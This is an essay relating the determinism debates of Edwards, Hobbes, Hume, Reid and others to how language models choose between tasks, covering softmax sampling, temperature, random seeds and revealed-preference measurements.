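# Predicting AI decisions from stable preferences and testing determinism in learned systems

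## What does it mean for a choice to be fixed, and for it to be foreseeable?

Determinism is the view that whatever happens follows from earlier conditions together with the laws of nature. Philosophers have long disputed whether it applies to choices. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the necessitarians Thomas Hobbes, Anthony Collins, Jonathan Edwards and Joseph Priestley argued that every choice follows necessarily from its causes, including motives. They were thinking mostly of human beings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer kind of chooser and much easier to experiment on. A researcher can give a model the same choice hundreds of times, estimate its preferences from the results, and check the estimate against choices the model has not yet made.

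Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty language models choose between tasks. For example, the prompt offers task A, which is to put 20 words into alphabetical order, and task B, which is to do the same with 40. The model must write A or B on the first line and then complete the task it picked. Suppose it writes A and sorts the 20 words. Did it have to pick A? Did a preference for the shorter list cause that choice? Could the company that built the model have known the choice beforehand?

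Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. People easily confuse them. Karl Popper, for example, defined determinism in terms of predictability.

### What each claim says

Whether a choice is fixed is a question about determinism. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, calls the world deterministic if natural law and the way things are at one time fix what happens afterward. A smaller system is deterministic if its complete state and its laws allow exactly one next state. In a computer program, the laws are the instructions, and the state is everything in memory that the instructions work on.

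An incomplete description of an earlier state may not determine what happens later. In one of Hoefer's examples, Mary stays outdoors because a bright blue star catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would stay, because the starlight had not yet entered it. A description of a language model can also leave something out, which makes the model look less deterministic than it is.

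Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Even if the model's pick is determined, it depends on the prompt, and the model might have picked B if the prompt had contained different tasks.

Motive determination is the claim that an agent's strongest motive at the moment of choice settles what the agent chooses. Edwards held this view of the human will. The claim is narrower than determinism because it specifies which causes settle the choice. Hoefer describes a man, Ted, who sees that the football is on, wants to repeat the pleasure of other Saturdays, feels a bit thirsty, and goes to the fridge for a beer. These motives explain the trip well enough, but they guarantee it only if nothing interferes. A phone call with tragic news or an asteroid strike would stop him, and nobody can list every such exception. If determinism is true,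 the trip follows without exception from the laws of nature and the state of the world in 1900, which is not one of Ted's motives.

A choice is foreseeable if a predictor can tell in advance what it will be. This depends on the predictor's knowledge and computing power, so the question has no definite answer until both are specified. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future from them. In a deterministic world, that intelligence could foresee everything. No human or computer has that knowledge and computing power, and Hoefer concludes that for finite predictors inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

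### Cases that separate them

A pseudo-random number generator is a short, deterministic program that has no motives and whose output looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. The sequence looks haphazard, but each number determines the next, so anyone who has the rule and the starting value can write it out. Real generators use far larger numbers and often more elaborate rules. With some common ones, an observer who knows the rule and has seen enough of the output can work out the rest without the starting value. Cryptographers design their generators to prevent this.

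An agent with a strong preference for short lists and a little physical noise, meaning disturbances that nothing earlier fixes, is largely predictable but not determined. The measured preferences of language models give an idea of how strong a preference can be. Wang and colleagues scored types of question on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, and found that the most and least preferred types usually lay more than 600 points apart. At a gap of 600, someone who always bet on the favourite would be right about 97 times in 100, but could not tell in advance which bets would fail. If the agent's noise came from a pseudo-random generator instead of a physical source, the generator would be part of the agent's complete state, and the agent would be deterministic.

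Motive determination can also hold where determinism fails. An agent might always follow its strongest motive even if the strength of its motives varied with the decay of a radioactive atom. The necessitarians would have rejected this case because they believed that motives themselves have necessary causes, but that claim needs its own argument.

Determined events can be hard to foresee for at least two reasons. One is chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences. Hoefer's example is an idealised billiard table with a convex obstacle on it. The ball's starting position and direction fix its path, but every bounce off the curved surface widens the gap between the true path and a slightly mistaken forecast, and after several bounces the forecast is useless. How random the ball's motion looks depends on how precisely and how often we record its position. If we record which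 quarter of the table it occupies every 30 seconds, the results will look random, but they won't if we record which two-centimetre square it occupies ten times a second.

The other reason a fixed choice can be unforeseeable is that predicting it takes too much computation. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is, as far as anyone knows, impractical for ordinary computers once the product has several hundred digits. Functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse are called one-way functions (mathematicians have not proved that any exist, but multiplication is a standard candidate). Imagine a program that publishes such a product and picks task A if the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3, and task B if it ends in 7 or 9. Whoever multiplied the primes knows the choice immediately, but outsiders can't feasibly work it out, even though the published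 number fully determines it.

Finally, a choice can be easy to foresee for reasons that have little to do with the options. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, favoured whichever of two workplace tasks came first in the prompt, by odds of 257 to 1 after accounting for the tasks themselves. Someone who knew only the order of the tasks would predict this model's choices very well but learn almost nothing about which work it prefers.

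| Case | One possible next state? | Does the strongest motive settle it? | Who can foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random generator | Yes | No, it has no motives | Anyone with the rule and starting value |
| Strong preference plus slight physical noise | No | Usually, but not every time | Anyone who knows the preference, with some errors |
| Strongest motive always wins, but motives vary by physical chance | No | Yes | Nobody, until the motives have formed |
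| Billiard ball and convex obstacle | Yes | No, it has no motives | A very exact observer, for a short time |
| Program that depends on secret primes | Yes | No, it has no motives | Whoever holds the primes |
| Model that nearly always takes the first option | Depends on how it runs | No, if motives concern the tasks | Anyone who knows the order |

### How a language model arrives at A

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets these weights through many small adjustments that raise the scores of the words that should follow a given text. In ordinary use, the weights do not change after training.

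The model works in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a single step in detail. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers that summarises the context. It compares this list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary, and each comparison produces a raw score, the token's logit. A rule turns the logits into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder selects one token. The program appends that token to the text and begins again. Each step is a choice from a finite set, but the possible continuations multiply quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so no one could foresee a model's answers by listing them all in advance.

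The rule that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax function. Suppose that the logits are 2 for the token A and 1 for the token B, and that every other token scores so low that we can ignore it. Writing *z* for a logit and *T* for the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the decoder favours high scores, the probability of A is

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{z_A/T}}{e^{z_A/T}+e^{z_B/T}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

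At temperature 1 the numerator is e², or 7.389, and the denominator is 7.389 + 2.718, so A has probability 0.731. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles both logits, to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.881. At temperature 2 it falls to 0.622. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, and in the limit the model always picks A. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs that accept that setting usually just take the highest-scoring token. The second form of the equation shows that only the gap between the logits matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. If the two scores were equal, a program that takes the top token would need a fixed rule to break the tie, such as the token's place in the vocabulary list, and that rule, rather than a motive, would determine the outcome.

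To choose between A, with probability 0.731, and B, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. It writes A if the number is below 0.731 and B otherwise. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.40 gives A and a draw of 0.80 gives B. At temperature 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.881, so both draws give A. The generator's starting value, called the seed, fixes the whole sequence of draws.

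Whether the model had to pick A depends on how the step is described. Hydari and Iqbal give two descriptions, both correct. If the description leaves out the generator's state, the output is a sample from a distribution, and B was possible. Once it includes that state, along with the weights, the text, the decoding procedure and the exact conditions of the arithmetic, the output is a function of its inputs, and only one token could have come next. Determinism is defined in terms of the complete state, which favours the second description. A commercial service may not meet the definition's conditions, however, because rounding in the arithmetic can vary with the load on the machine.

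The example also simplifies by treating the choice as one token. *Social Priors* (2026) does the same, measuring a model's choice between two tasks as the pair of first-token probabilities for the letters A and B. But nine of the twenty models that Wang and colleagues tested always write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For those models, the final logits depend on every token of the reasoning, and each of those tokens may have been sampled at random.

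### Preference and utility

Researchers on language models commonly use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one option over another. Wang and colleagues use the word this way expressly to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. A disposition concerns what would happen over a range of occasions. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, and a model disposed towards short lists can still pick a long one on a given occasion.

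In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions, rather than regularities in behaviour or mental states, and that they depend on beliefs and can arise from different causal mechanisms. In the sorting case, for example, a model that misread 40 as 4 would pick B because of its false belief, though its preference for less sorting would be unchanged. Since the mechanism can vary, both brains and trained networks could have preferences on Guala's account, so we can speak of a model's preferences without deciding anything about its inner life.

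A stated preference is what an agent says it would prefer when nothing follows from the answer. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the agent's actual choices. This is why the model in the sorting experiment has to do the work it picks. A preference is stable if it stays the same when wording, order, setting and time change.

A utility is a number assigned to an option, with preferred options getting higher numbers. It need not measure enjoyment. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, for instance, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed models two tasks at a time, let them choose which to complete, and found the utilities that best fitted the choices. Utilities can represent only consistent preferences. If an agent prefers sorting to translating, translating to writing metaphors, and writing metaphors to sorting, no assignment of utilities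 will fit.

The logits in the A/B example are naturally read as the strengths of the model's motives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) similarly treats logits as utilities to which the temperature adds random noise. On this reading, the motive for A is stronger than the motive for B by 1. At temperature 1, the model still picks B about 27 times in 100, with the same two strengths each time. The stronger motive settles the choice only as the temperature goes to 0.

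The logits belong to the letters A and B, so they reflect each option's position as well as its task. Suppose we swap the two tasks and A still leads, now by 0.2. If the effects of task and position add, then 0.6 of the original gap of 1 came from being first in the list and 0.4 from the shorter task. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a menu can change the value a model attaches to it, so *Social Priors* includes every pair in both orders.

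At temperature 1, we can calculate exactly how well the maker could have predicted the choice in this example. An outsider who has watched many trials will learn that A comes up about 73 per cent of the time, and can do no better than predict A every time. An engineer can get the probability from the logits without watching any trials, but her best possible accuracy is still 0.731 unless she also knows the state of the random number generator, which would let her compute the draw and be right every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the best possible accuracy without the generator's state to 0.881, with no change to the weights.

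All of this assumes that the prompt already exists. While the company is still training the model, there are no logits for this choice, so the company has to predict it from what it knows about the training. That knowledge may be a poor guide. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they measured, including the aversion to tedious work, have no obvious source in training objectives. However, they could not test where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models at earlier stages of training.

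## Why did Edwards and the other necessitarians hold that the strongest motive decides?

In the sorting example, the motive for A was stronger than the motive for B, yet at temperature 1 the model picked B about 27 times in 100. Edwards argued in *On the Freedom of the Will* (1754) that this could never happen to a person, because the strongest motive in the mind at the moment of choosing always determines the choice.

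Edwards was a Calvinist minister in colonial New England who completed the book at a mission in Stockbridge, Massachusetts, after his congregation dismissed him in 1750 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jonathan Edwards*). Calvinists believed that God had chosen whom to save regardless of what those people would do. Their critics replied that a person whose choices are necessary cannot deserve praise or blame. Edwards called these critics Arminians, after the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius, but his actual opponents were mostly later English writers, as Thomason (2012) points out in *Jonathan Edwards on the Freedom and the Will*: the clergyman Daniel Whitby, the amateur theologian Thomas Chubb, and the hymn writer Isaac Watts.

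According to Edwards, Arminian liberty meant that the will determines its own acts, the mind is evenly balanced before it chooses, and the choice has no fixed connection with anything earlier. He thought such liberty was impossible and that nobody needs it to be responsible.

### What counts as the strongest motive

Edwards defined the will as whatever the mind chooses with, and he held that to choose is to prefer. John Locke had suggested that will and desire can conflict, as when someone I cannot refuse makes me plead with a third person and I hope, while speaking, that the plea fails. Edwards answered that this case involves two objects, saying the words and their effect. All things considered, I want to say the words, and I also want them not to work. My will and my desire agree about each object considered separately.

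Edwards defined a motive as "the whole of that which moves, excites, or invites the mind to volition". In ordinary speech, a man with three reasons for staying at home has three motives, but Edwards counts them as one complex motive with their combined strength. Thomason compares this to forces on an object combining into a single resultant force. He also quotes a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin taught Joseph Priestley to weigh reasons on paper: list those for and against, estimate their weights, cross out reasons that balance, such as one on the first side against two on the other, and see what is left. Franklin allowed a day or two for second thoughts. Thomason reads Edwards as having in mind something more like a simple mechanism, whose output is whatever the person most prefers when the choice is made.

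Edwards thought it obvious that a thing wholly out of the mind's view cannot move the mind, so only what the mind perceives can be a motive. In a language model, the pseudo-random draw that makes the model write B happens after the network has scored the options, so it is hard to see how the draw could be part of anything the model has in view. Such a model can be fully deterministic and still break Edwards's rule.

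By the strength of a motive, Edwards meant its "previous tendency", the degree to which it tends to move the will before the will has acted. Chubb had written that the weaker motive sometimes prevails, unless we perversely use "strongest" to mean whichever motive won. Edwards also rejected that meaning, and he used the word "previous" to exclude it. He thought a motive already has its strength when the choice begins, as a stone has its weight before anyone weighs it. But he gave no way to measure that strength apart from the choice, and Thomas Reid and Daniel Whedon later attacked the doctrine on this point.

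Edwards also put his thesis another way: the will always is "as the greatest apparent good is". By "good" he meant only "agreeable", which included relief from discomfort. How agreeable an option seems depends partly on the pleasure or trouble the person expects from it, how soon it will come, how probable the pleasure seems, and how vividly the person imagines it. A man who has just tasted a fruit has a livelier idea of it than a man who only remembers one, and this alone can decide the choice. Edwards said that these factors combine in some way, but he proposed no formula. The person's temper and current state matter too, so the same object may attract one man and repel another, or attract the same man one day and not the next.

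Edwards gives the example of a drunkard with liquor in front of him. The man may judge that tomorrow's misery will outweigh tonight's pleasure, and drink anyway. Edwards held that the strongest motive still decides, because the man is choosing between two present acts, drinking and leaving the glass alone, and drinking now seems more agreeable. The judgment of reason is one influence on the choice, but other influences are often stronger. So the doctrine does not imply that people follow their interests, or even their own opinion of their interests.

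Edwards noticed a difficulty in this version of the thesis. He wrote that an option's appearing most agreeable to the mind and the mind's preferring it "seem scarcely distinct", so he avoided saying that the greatest apparent good determines the choice. In his more careful wording, the choice is determined by whatever in the object, or in the mind's view of it, makes the option appear agreeable.

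### Why the will cannot choose its own choices

The Arminians held that a choice is free only if the will itself determines it. Edwards assumed that the will could determine its choices only in the way it determines the movements of the hands and feet, by choosing them. Every free choice then needs an earlier choice, and if the earlier choice must also be free, it needs another.

Suppose each choice in a series of five determines the next. If the first is free, an earlier choice must have determined it, which is impossible because there is no earlier choice. If the first is not free, something other than the will determined it, and through it the other four. Edwards compared the series to a chain. When someone pulls the first link, each link moves the next, but no part of the chain moves itself, and the same would be true of a chain with ten thousand links.

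Edwards rejected the three replies he could think of. The first is that the determining choice does not come earlier in time than the act it determines. He answered that the act would still depend on the choice, just as each link of a taut chain pulls the next even if all the links move at the same instant. The second is that the will determines its act in performing it. The act would then be its own cause, which does not explain why the person chose this and not something else. The third is that the choice has no cause, in which case the will did not determine it either.

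Watts instead replied that minds are active by nature and so do not need causes the way bodies do. Edwards answered that an active nature could explain why a mind acts at all, but not why it performs one particular act, since the same active nature is present when a man stands up and when he sits down.

The regress argument needs no theology, but it depends heavily on the premise that a mind can determine its choice only by a further act of choosing. Samuel Clarke and, after Edwards, Reid held instead that the agent begins the action without a prior act of choice. Edwards thought this left the same problem, since we could still ask why the agent began this action and not another. Even if he is right, the argument shows only that not every choice can come from an earlier choice. It leaves open whether the first choice comes from a motive, from some other cause or from nothing.

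### From causes to motives

To exclude the last of these, Edwards argued that nothing begins to exist without a cause. He used "cause" broadly, for any earlier thing that is part of the reason why an event happened, so the sun's absence counts as a cause of the night's dew. He called the principle a dictate of common sense and argued that without it we could not infer God's existence from the world's. He added that we could not know anything beyond our present ideas, including our own past, because we know all of this by reasoning from effects to causes.

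Edwards's most interesting argument is that if choices came from nothing, there would be no explanation for why nothing produces only choices, and only in minds. "Contingence is blind", he wrote, and cannot select one sort of event. When water and no other substance keeps falling from the sky, we conclude that something is responsible. Anyone who says that choices can do without causes because of their nature is still giving a reason for their existence. Besides, the nature of a choice cannot help to produce it before it exists.

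Edwards then argued that causes make their effects necessary. If a set of conditions is enough to produce an effect at one time, exactly the same conditions must be enough at any other time. If the effect sometimes fails to follow, the conditions were never enough, and something else made the difference. By this reasoning, identical circumstances always lead to identical choices.

This step introduces determinism, and it is the most doubtful one for a modern reader. In the standard account of radioactive decay, an atom's structure fixes the probability that it will decay within the next hour, but nothing fixes whether it does. Decay is still orderly, since each kind of unstable atom breaks down in its own characteristic ways and at its own average rate. Edwards considered only two possibilities, that a cause guarantees its effect or that there is no cause and anything could happen. He left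 out causes that make their effects likely without guaranteeing them. If choices have causes of that sort, every choice can have a cause even though some could have gone the other way.

Edwards reasoned that anyone who wills is aiming at something, and that whatever attracts him to it is a motive. If motives excite choices, they cause them. Chubb agreed that nobody acts without a motive but added that a person can decide which motive to follow. Edwards found this incoherent because deciding to yield to a thing's attraction is already choosing it, so the motive would come too late to cause the choice.

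Edwards argued that if the will could go against its motives, it could just as well act without any. He imagined a hungry man with two kinds of food before him, who has more appetite for one and no other reason to take either. If the man takes the food he wants less, his preference has no basis in anything he sees, because everything that favours one food over the other favours the one he rejected. Edwards compared such a will to a pair of scales to which God has given the power to lower the lighter pan. The motion of those scales would plainly not depend on the weights.

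The comparison with scales proves less than Edwards wanted. Scales with a slight tremor might lower the heavier pan 97 times in 100, so their motion would depend on the weights, but not completely. Edwards would insist that the tremor has a cause. It may, but then something other than the weights decided the other three cases, and a cause other than motives could decide some choices in the same way. To get from "every choice has a cause" to "the strongest motive decides", Edwards must also claim that nothing outside the mind's view ever decides a choice.

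### Choosing between equal things

Watts had claimed that we often decide without any prevailing motive, as when we take one of two identical eggs or cakes. Edwards replied that choosing while perfectly indifferent would mean preferring something without having a preference, and he offered a different explanation of such cases.

Edwards argued that Watts had confused indifference between objects with indifference between acts. He imagined being asked to touch a square on a chessboard when he had no reason to prefer any of the 64. First he decides to touch some square, perhaps to oblige a friend. Then he decides to let accident pick it, for instance by taking whichever square his eye is on. Finally he touches that square, because doing so carries out the plan. He has a motive at each step, though he never prefers the square itself. Edwards added that the accident has causes too, as do the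 fall of a die and the drifting of dust in the air.

Thomason asks whether Edwards has introduced a regress of his own. There are many ways to leave the choice to accident, such as taking the square nearest the thumb or the last one a fly walked over. If the mind must prefer one of these methods, it needs a motive for that preference, and perhaps another accident to supply it. Thomason thinks the regress stops if people and donkeys have a built-in mechanism that takes a set of options and returns one of them. Attention and perception might do this. That seems right, but Edwards would then have to concede that a cause other than a motive settles which square the finger touches, because such a mechanism works outside the mind's view.

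### The argument from foreknowledge

Only one of the supports for the causal principle required God, but the argument from foreknowledge depends on him. Edwards addressed it to readers who accepted the Bible, and he began by collecting prophecies about what people would freely do. God told Moses that Pharaoh would refuse to let the Israelites go. A prophet foretold King Josiah by name and described his campaign against idolatry more than three hundred years before his birth, and Jesus told Peter that Peter would deny him. Edwards argued that God must have known about these acts to foretell them with certainty, and that since history depends on millions of such acts, God must know them all.

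Edwards then argues from God's knowledge to the necessity of the choice, using two principles from the first part of the book.

1. Before a person chose, God already knew what the choice would be.
2. God's having known it is now past, and what is past can no longer be otherwise.
3. God cannot be mistaken, so his knowledge has an infallible connection with the choice.
4. Whatever has an infallible connection with something that cannot be otherwise cannot be otherwise itself.

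The choice was therefore necessary before the person made it. Edwards needs the second premise, the fixity of the past, because God's foreknowledge alone does not make a choice necessary. If God knows that I will stay, then I will stay, but it does not follow that I must, any more than I must stay because a friend knows that I will. Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham dispute the second premise. They say that God's having known yesterday what I would do tomorrow is not wholly a fact about yesterday, so it need not be fixed in the way that yesterday's rain is.

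Edwards held that God's foreknowledge proves that people's choices are necessary but does not make them so. He also argued that there would be no evidence of a future event unconnected to anything that already exists, and that even God cannot know a thing for which there is no evidence.

Thomason offers a version of the argument that doesn't involve God. His example is the claim that he will decide before seven o'clock to end his talk. If the decision is contingent, there is a possible future in which he does not make it, and in that future it would be true that nobody had known he would. Thomason argues that if this could turn out to be true, then nobody knows now that he will make the decision. This last step is weak, because we usually say that people know things they could conceivably be wrong about, such as where they parked the car. The argument works for knowledge that excludes every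 possibility of error, but without God it is unclear that anyone has such knowledge of a future choice.

This argument depends on God's infallible foreknowledge of agents' choices, not on his having made the agents. It would work equally well with an onlooker who had the same knowledge, whereas human designers of AI systems made their agents but lack that knowledge. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the choice was fixed, but not that the strongest motive fixed it, because something else could have.

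Edwards distinguished contingency from unpredictability. In common speech, he observed, people call an event contingent when they cannot see how it is connected to its causes and so cannot foresee it. Philosophers use the word for an event that has no such connection. He accepted that much human conduct is contingent in the first sense but denied that anything is contingent in the second.

### Natural and moral necessity

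Edwards distinguished two kinds of necessity to answer the objection that blame is unfair if every choice is necessary. Natural necessity comes from causes such as the structure of the body or the force of gravity. A wounded man feels pain and an unsupported man falls, whatever they want. Moral necessity comes from habits, inclinations and motives. A child who loves his father may be morally unable to kill him, and a malicious man may be morally unable to be kind to an enemy.

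Edwards argued that moral necessity is no weaker than natural necessity. In his example, a person with twenty degrees of strength can overcome ten degrees of contrary inclination, but not thirty. Since nobody's strength is infinite, some motives must be irresistible. He said the two kinds of necessity differ mainly in what they connect, rather than in how firmly they connect it.

They differ a great deal in what they excuse. Edwards thought that words like "cannot" and "unable" get their ordinary meaning from cases where someone tries and fails. A prisoner cannot leave, however much he wants to, because the door will not open. But a drunkard who "cannot" put down the cup could lower his arm if he chose to, so "nothing is wanting but a will". Liberty in the everyday sense is the power to do as one pleases, regardless of how one came to have those preferences. We now call such views compatibilist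 because they treat determinism and responsibility as compatible, and Thomason calls Edwards's version uncompromising.

Edwards then tried to show that the Arminians' standard had consequences they could not accept. As Thomason sets out the argument, the stronger a person's inducement to do wrong, the greater their moral inability to refrain. If moral inability excused people, the criminals who most wanted to commit their crimes would be the most excusable, and a settled habit of cruelty would be a better defence than a passing temper. The same standard would deny credit to good people, because a truly honest person is hardly able to cheat. Edwards added that Christians praise God for being good even though he cannot be otherwise.

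A remaining objection is that the malicious man did not choose to become malicious, or that if he did, an earlier disposition led him to. Edwards replied that an act is wicked because of its nature, not its cause. If someone corrupted the man, both the corrupting and the man's malice deserve condemnation. Edwards's regress argument gives this reply some support, because a person who had to choose his own character before he could be blamed would already need a character to make that choice. But a critic can accept the regress and conclude that nobody deserves punishment for anything. Edwards's answer to that critic relied on common sense, since people do blame the malicious without asking how they became so.

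Edwards acknowledged that people can have habits they don't want. A man may want not to drink next week, take precautions, and still drink out of habit when the time comes. Edwards called this a miserable slavery. He explained it as a conflict between what the man wills at one time and what he wills at another, because he thought a person could not make a choice and resist it at the same moment.

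### Where the other necessitarians differed

Whitby complained that the Calvinist idea of liberty was the same as that of Thomas Hobbes, whom many Christians regarded as an atheist. Edwards replied that he had never read Hobbes and that a truth does not become false because a bad man once held it. Their views do resemble each other. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described deliberation as an alternation of appetites and aversions, and the will as the last of these, immediately before the action. He saw no need for a separate faculty to choose among them, and he said that animals deliberate and will too. Hobbes identified the will by its place in the sequence, whereas Edwards identified the deciding motive by its strength. Hobbes also thought the final appetite was only part of the cause of an action. In his dispute with Bishop John Bramhall, he compared the last judgment before an action to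 the last feather that breaks a horse's back, which does so only because of all the feathers already there.

Anthony Collins, a friend of Locke, anticipated much of Edwards's case in *A Philosophical Inquiry Concerning Human Liberty* (1717), including the argument from divine foreknowledge. Like Edwards, he claimed only a moral necessity, and he wrote that people differ from clocks because reason and the senses determine what they do. He went further than Edwards on the example of the two eggs, denying that the alternatives are ever equal once we take into account everything about the chooser, including habits and passing states of the body. This makes it more plausible that something always determines the choice, but harder to call that cause a motive.

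Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that there is always a prevailing reason for a choice, and that the reason inclines without necessitating. Unlike the Arminians, he thought that the prevailing inclination wins every time. He declined to call the result necessary because the opposite choice involves no contradiction, as a four-sided triangle would. Edwards called any full and fixed connection "necessary", which includes the certain connection Leibniz described. The two would make the same forecast about every choice, so no observation of choices could decide between them. They disagreed more substantially about what can incline a mind. Leibniz believed that we have countless perceptions too faint to notice, and that these can tip a choice that seems perfectly balanced. In the *Theodicy* (1710), he said that a donkey midway between two equal bales of hay would not starve, because no line through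 the donkey could divide the whole universe into matching halves.

David Hume drew on different evidence from Hobbes and Collins, who had argued that choices must have necessary causes, as Edwards would a few years later. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asked what we observe when we call anything necessary. He found only that events of one kind are regularly followed by events of another, and that we come to expect the second when we see the first. He argued that human actions meet this standard as well as falling stones do. His example is a prisoner without money or influence, who sees that he is confined as surely by the gaoler's character as by the walls. When he tries to escape, he works on the stone and iron because he thinks they are more likely to give way than the gaoler. On the way to the scaffold, he is as certain that the guards will stay loyal and let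 him die as he is that the axe will kill him.

The example is good evidence that motives and character allow prediction, but weaker evidence that they fix every choice, because some guards have taken bribes. Hume compared such exceptions to a stopped watch. A peasant may say that the watch just does not always go right, but a watchmaker looks for a grain of dust because he has often found one before. Hume thought that an observer who knew every detail of a person's situation and temper could likewise explain a choice that surprised everybody else. He was extrapolating from the cases we can explain to those we cannot, which would look equally reasonable if a small part of human conduct were random.

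Priestley, the chemist and minister to whom Franklin had sent his method, gave the clearest statement of what the doctrine denies. In *The Doctrine of Philosophical Necessity Illustrated* (1777), he allowed that people can do whatever they will, but denied that they could do either of two things when all the previous circumstances, including their state of mind and their view of the matter, are exactly the same. A man who regrets an action may imagine that he would act differently if he were back in that situation. Priestley thought this a delusion, because the man imagines himself there with what he has learned since. If he had only the dispositions and opinions he had then, he would do the same thing again. Unlike Edwards, Priestley was also a materialist who thought that the mind is the working of the brain, so he counted the law that governs motives among the laws of nature.

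Arthur Schopenhauer shifted attention from the motive to the person it acts on. In his prize essay on the freedom of the will (1839), he called a motive a cause that works through knowledge, and he added that a cause never produces an effect alone. Heat melts wax but hardens clay, and the effect of a motive likewise depends on the person's character, which Schopenhauer thought was individual, inborn and unchanging. He described a man who finishes work at six in the evening and reflects that he could go to the club, climb the tower to watch the sunset, or walk out of the gate and never come back, and who then, just as freely, goes home to his wife. Schopenhauer compared him to water that reflects that it can make high waves, as it can in a stormy sea, and then lies still in its pond. The man can do any of these things if he wills it, but with his character and that evening's motives he can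 will only one. Schopenhauer thought the man could not tell which by looking inward, because people learn their own characters as they learn those of others, from what they do, and are sometimes surprised.

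## Does "the strongest motive wins" say anything that could be false?

Schopenhauer's man learns what he most wanted by seeing what he does. Suppose observers can learn it only that way too. When he goes home to his wife, they can say that his strongest motive won, but they could have said the same if he had climbed the tower. The claim fits every possible outcome, so they can't use it to predict what he will do.

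The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pressed this objection in the fourth essay of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). Jonathan Bennett put that essay into modern English as *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (Reid, 2004). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid's opponents included Locke, Collins, Hume and Priestley, who tended to think that people have power over their actions but not over their wills.

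### Reid's objection

Reid complained that people who treated the thesis as self-evident had never given a rule for telling which of two motives is stronger. Motives of the same kind are easy to compare, since a large bribe tempts people more than a small one. Comparing money with fame, or duty with worldly interest, is much harder.

The claim that the strongest motive wins could be false only if we measure strength by something other than which motive prevails. Otherwise it means only that "the strongest motive is the strongest motive", and nothing about human conduct follows. To test the claim, we have to specify another measure of strength and check whether the motive that is strongest by that measure always prevails.

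Reid observed that people often break even the best laws in spite of the penalties. Each time, a necessitarian has to conclude that the threat of punishment was too weak. If the lawbreaker had obeyed, the necessitarian would have concluded that the threat was strong enough, and he had no way of knowing which it was until the person acted. Reid also mentioned obstinacy and caprice, which can make a person resist the only apparent motive. A necessitarian may answer that the obstinate person has a second motive, the wish not to be pushed around. That may be true, but if motives can be added after the choice is known, the claim that the strongest motive wins fits any choice.

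Edwards could reply that he had defined strength as a tendency the motive has before the will acts. Reid considered a similar reply, in which strength causes a motive to prevail and we infer the cause from the effect, as we infer which weight is heavier from the way the scale tips. Reid answered that this assumes what the necessitarian has to prove, that motives are the only causes of actions. He compared motives to lawyers arguing before a judge. A ruling for one side does not show that its lawyer was the more powerful speaker, because the judge made the decision.

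Reid was right that a motive's winning does not show that it caused the choice. But inferring a cause from its effect is not circular if the cause has other effects we can check. If a stone outweighs a brick on a balance, we expect the stone to stretch a spring further. If the brick also outweighs a book, we expect the stone to outweigh the book. Either expectation could be wrong, so "the heavier pan sinks" is more than a definition. Edwards's reply works if a motive's strength also has effects beyond the one choice from which we inferred it.

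### Measuring strength before the choice

If we had a formula for combining the factors Edwards listed, such as the size, nearness and probability of the expected pleasure, we could calculate the strengths of motives in advance. Suppose strength is pleasure times probability, divided by one plus the delay in days. A 50% chance of a treat worth 10 today then has strength 5, and a certain treat worth 12 in two days has strength 4. If someone picks the second treat, either the formula is wrong or the person didn't act on the stronger motive. Edwards proposed no formula, so he could always have said that whichever one we tried was wrong.

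Reid offered two measures of his own. What he called animal motives, such as hunger, push on the will directly, and we feel their strength in the effort it takes to resist them. Rational motives are convictions about what we ought to do or what would be good for us, and the strongest is the one our duty and real happiness most require us to follow. The strongest motive loses by the first measure whenever a hungry person keeps a fast, and by the second whenever someone knowingly does something foolish. Reid concluded that the strongest motive does not always win by either measure, though he believed that the strongest appetite does among the lower animals.

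Reid showed that two partial measures fail to predict every choice, but this weakens Edwards's position less than Reid supposed. Edwards had said that cravings and the judgment of reason both contribute to one total, and that only the total decides. Measuring only the fasting person's hunger leaves out the religious conviction on the other side. Edwards could therefore accept Reid's result, but he still has no way to measure the total.

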